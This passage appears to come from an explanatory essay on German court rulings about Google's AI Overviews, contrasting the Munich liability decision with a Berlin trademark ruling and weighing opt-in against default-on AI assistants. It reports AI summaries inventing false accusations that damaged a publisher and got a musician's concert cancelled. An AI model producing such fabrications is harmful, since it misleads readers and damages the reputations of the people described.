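Google had argued that it didn't adopt other websites' content as its own, and that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly, according to the German broadcaster DW. The court replied that a statement's author is liable even if readers could discover that it is false. It compared people who read only the summary to people who read only a newspaper's front page. It added that the summaries would be far less useful if everyone had to check all the links. The evidence on clicking supports the court here, since people seldom open the sources a summary cites.

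Finally, the court worried that victims would have nobody to sue. The publisher couldn't sue the linked websites, because none of them had made the false claim.

### Other German courts disagree

The Munich ruling isn't final. Google told Tech Times that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal.

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, rejected a perfume company's request for an injunction. When people asked for cheap imitations of its perfumes, AI Overviews and AI Mode named some and linked to the sellers. The company argued that this infringed its trademarks. Under EU trademark law, a company "uses" a trademark only if it actively controls that use and makes it part of its own commercial communication. The court found that the search company did neither, because it didn't steer the content of the summaries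 and only provided the technical means to present other people's content.

The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws to different facts. The Berlin summaries seem to have reflected their sources fairly accurately, while the Munich summary contained invented connections. But the courts disagree about how much control Google has. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* argues that the Berlin view is weak because the provider chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers appear. This seems to describe the technology correctly, though controlling a system in general is different from choosing each sentence it writes.

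Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability. Courts in Frankfurt and Hamm accepted liability under competition law, at least in principle, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, but that list omits Berlin. By October, Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, counted two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could settle part of the disagreement.

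### What liability can and can't fix

Liability gives a company a reason to check its summaries, correct them faster or show none when a query links a name with a crime. This can reduce errors without readers having to do anything. Google argued at the Munich hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court noted that Google had offered no evidence for this. A more likely drawback is that Google would withhold accurate warnings along with false ones, so people looking up a real scam would learn less about it.

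The Munich ruling protects the company described in the summary, but not the summary's readers. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a drug or misses a voter registration deadline because of an AI answer would need a different legal claim. Most of those errors don't damage anyone's reputation, so nobody has the same reason to sue over them as the company did.

The ruling may also help less when a summary accurately repeats a false claim from a web page. The court put most weight on claims that appeared in none of the sources. If Google had copied the accusation from a website, it could have argued more plausibly that the words weren't its own, and the publisher could have sued the website.

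It is too soon after the rulings to tell whether liability lowers error rates. One company got its summary corrected after a lawsuit, but that is not evidence that Google has changed how it handles other names.

### The case for leaving assistants on

Many people who would benefit from an assistant will never set one up because they haven't heard of chatbots or don't know how to use them. An opt-in assistant would mostly reach people who already use AI, while an automatic summary also reaches people who wouldn't know what to turn on.

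People can also underrate products they haven't tried, as many Google users did with Bing. Someone who turns down an AI assistant because of something they read two years ago may be making the same mistake, and a default gives them a chance to correct it.

Quality is also rising, as Oumi's test of AI Overviews showed, and people get the improvements without doing anything. If a summary is right more often than the page someone would otherwise have read, putting it behind a button makes people less well informed. In the British experiment, chatbots informed people about as well as search engines did.

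Leaving a summary on the page also asks little of people who don't want it, since they can scroll past.

These arguments depend on how the assistant's answers compare with what people would have read instead, which researchers have not measured for most everyday searches. As accuracy rises, people may also stop looking for mistakes because they rarely see them. That risk is a reason to measure how many errors people accept, but it doesn't show that they would do better without the assistant.

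### The case for asking first

Consent matters even if the assistant is accurate. Some people avoid chatbots because they doubt the answers, yet still get AI summaries when they search. In effect, they have already declined to use AI, and the automatic summaries override that decision. A company that is confident people want its assistant could ask them before turning it on.

Asking people first also preserves the habit of going to a source. Those who said no would keep reading the original pages, so more people could notice when a widely shared answer was wrong.

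Making the assistant opt-in would mainly protect people who don't opt in, because requesting an answer doesn't seem to make people check it.

The case for asking before turning on an assistant is clearest for children. Parents and schools can't switch off Google's AI Overviews, which did worse than AI Mode in Common Sense Media's safety tests. A nine-year-old can't give meaningful consent to an assistant, so Google would have to ask a parent or school. Keeping summaries off would be less convenient for children, but they could still use ordinary search. Google could set a different default for adults and leave summaries on for them.

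A searcher's consent to AI summaries does not protect the people they describe. Neither MacIsaac nor the German publisher could opt out of the summaries that strangers saw about them. If the summaries had been opt-in, fewer people would have read the false claims, but one reader who had turned the feature on could still have got MacIsaac's concert cancelled.
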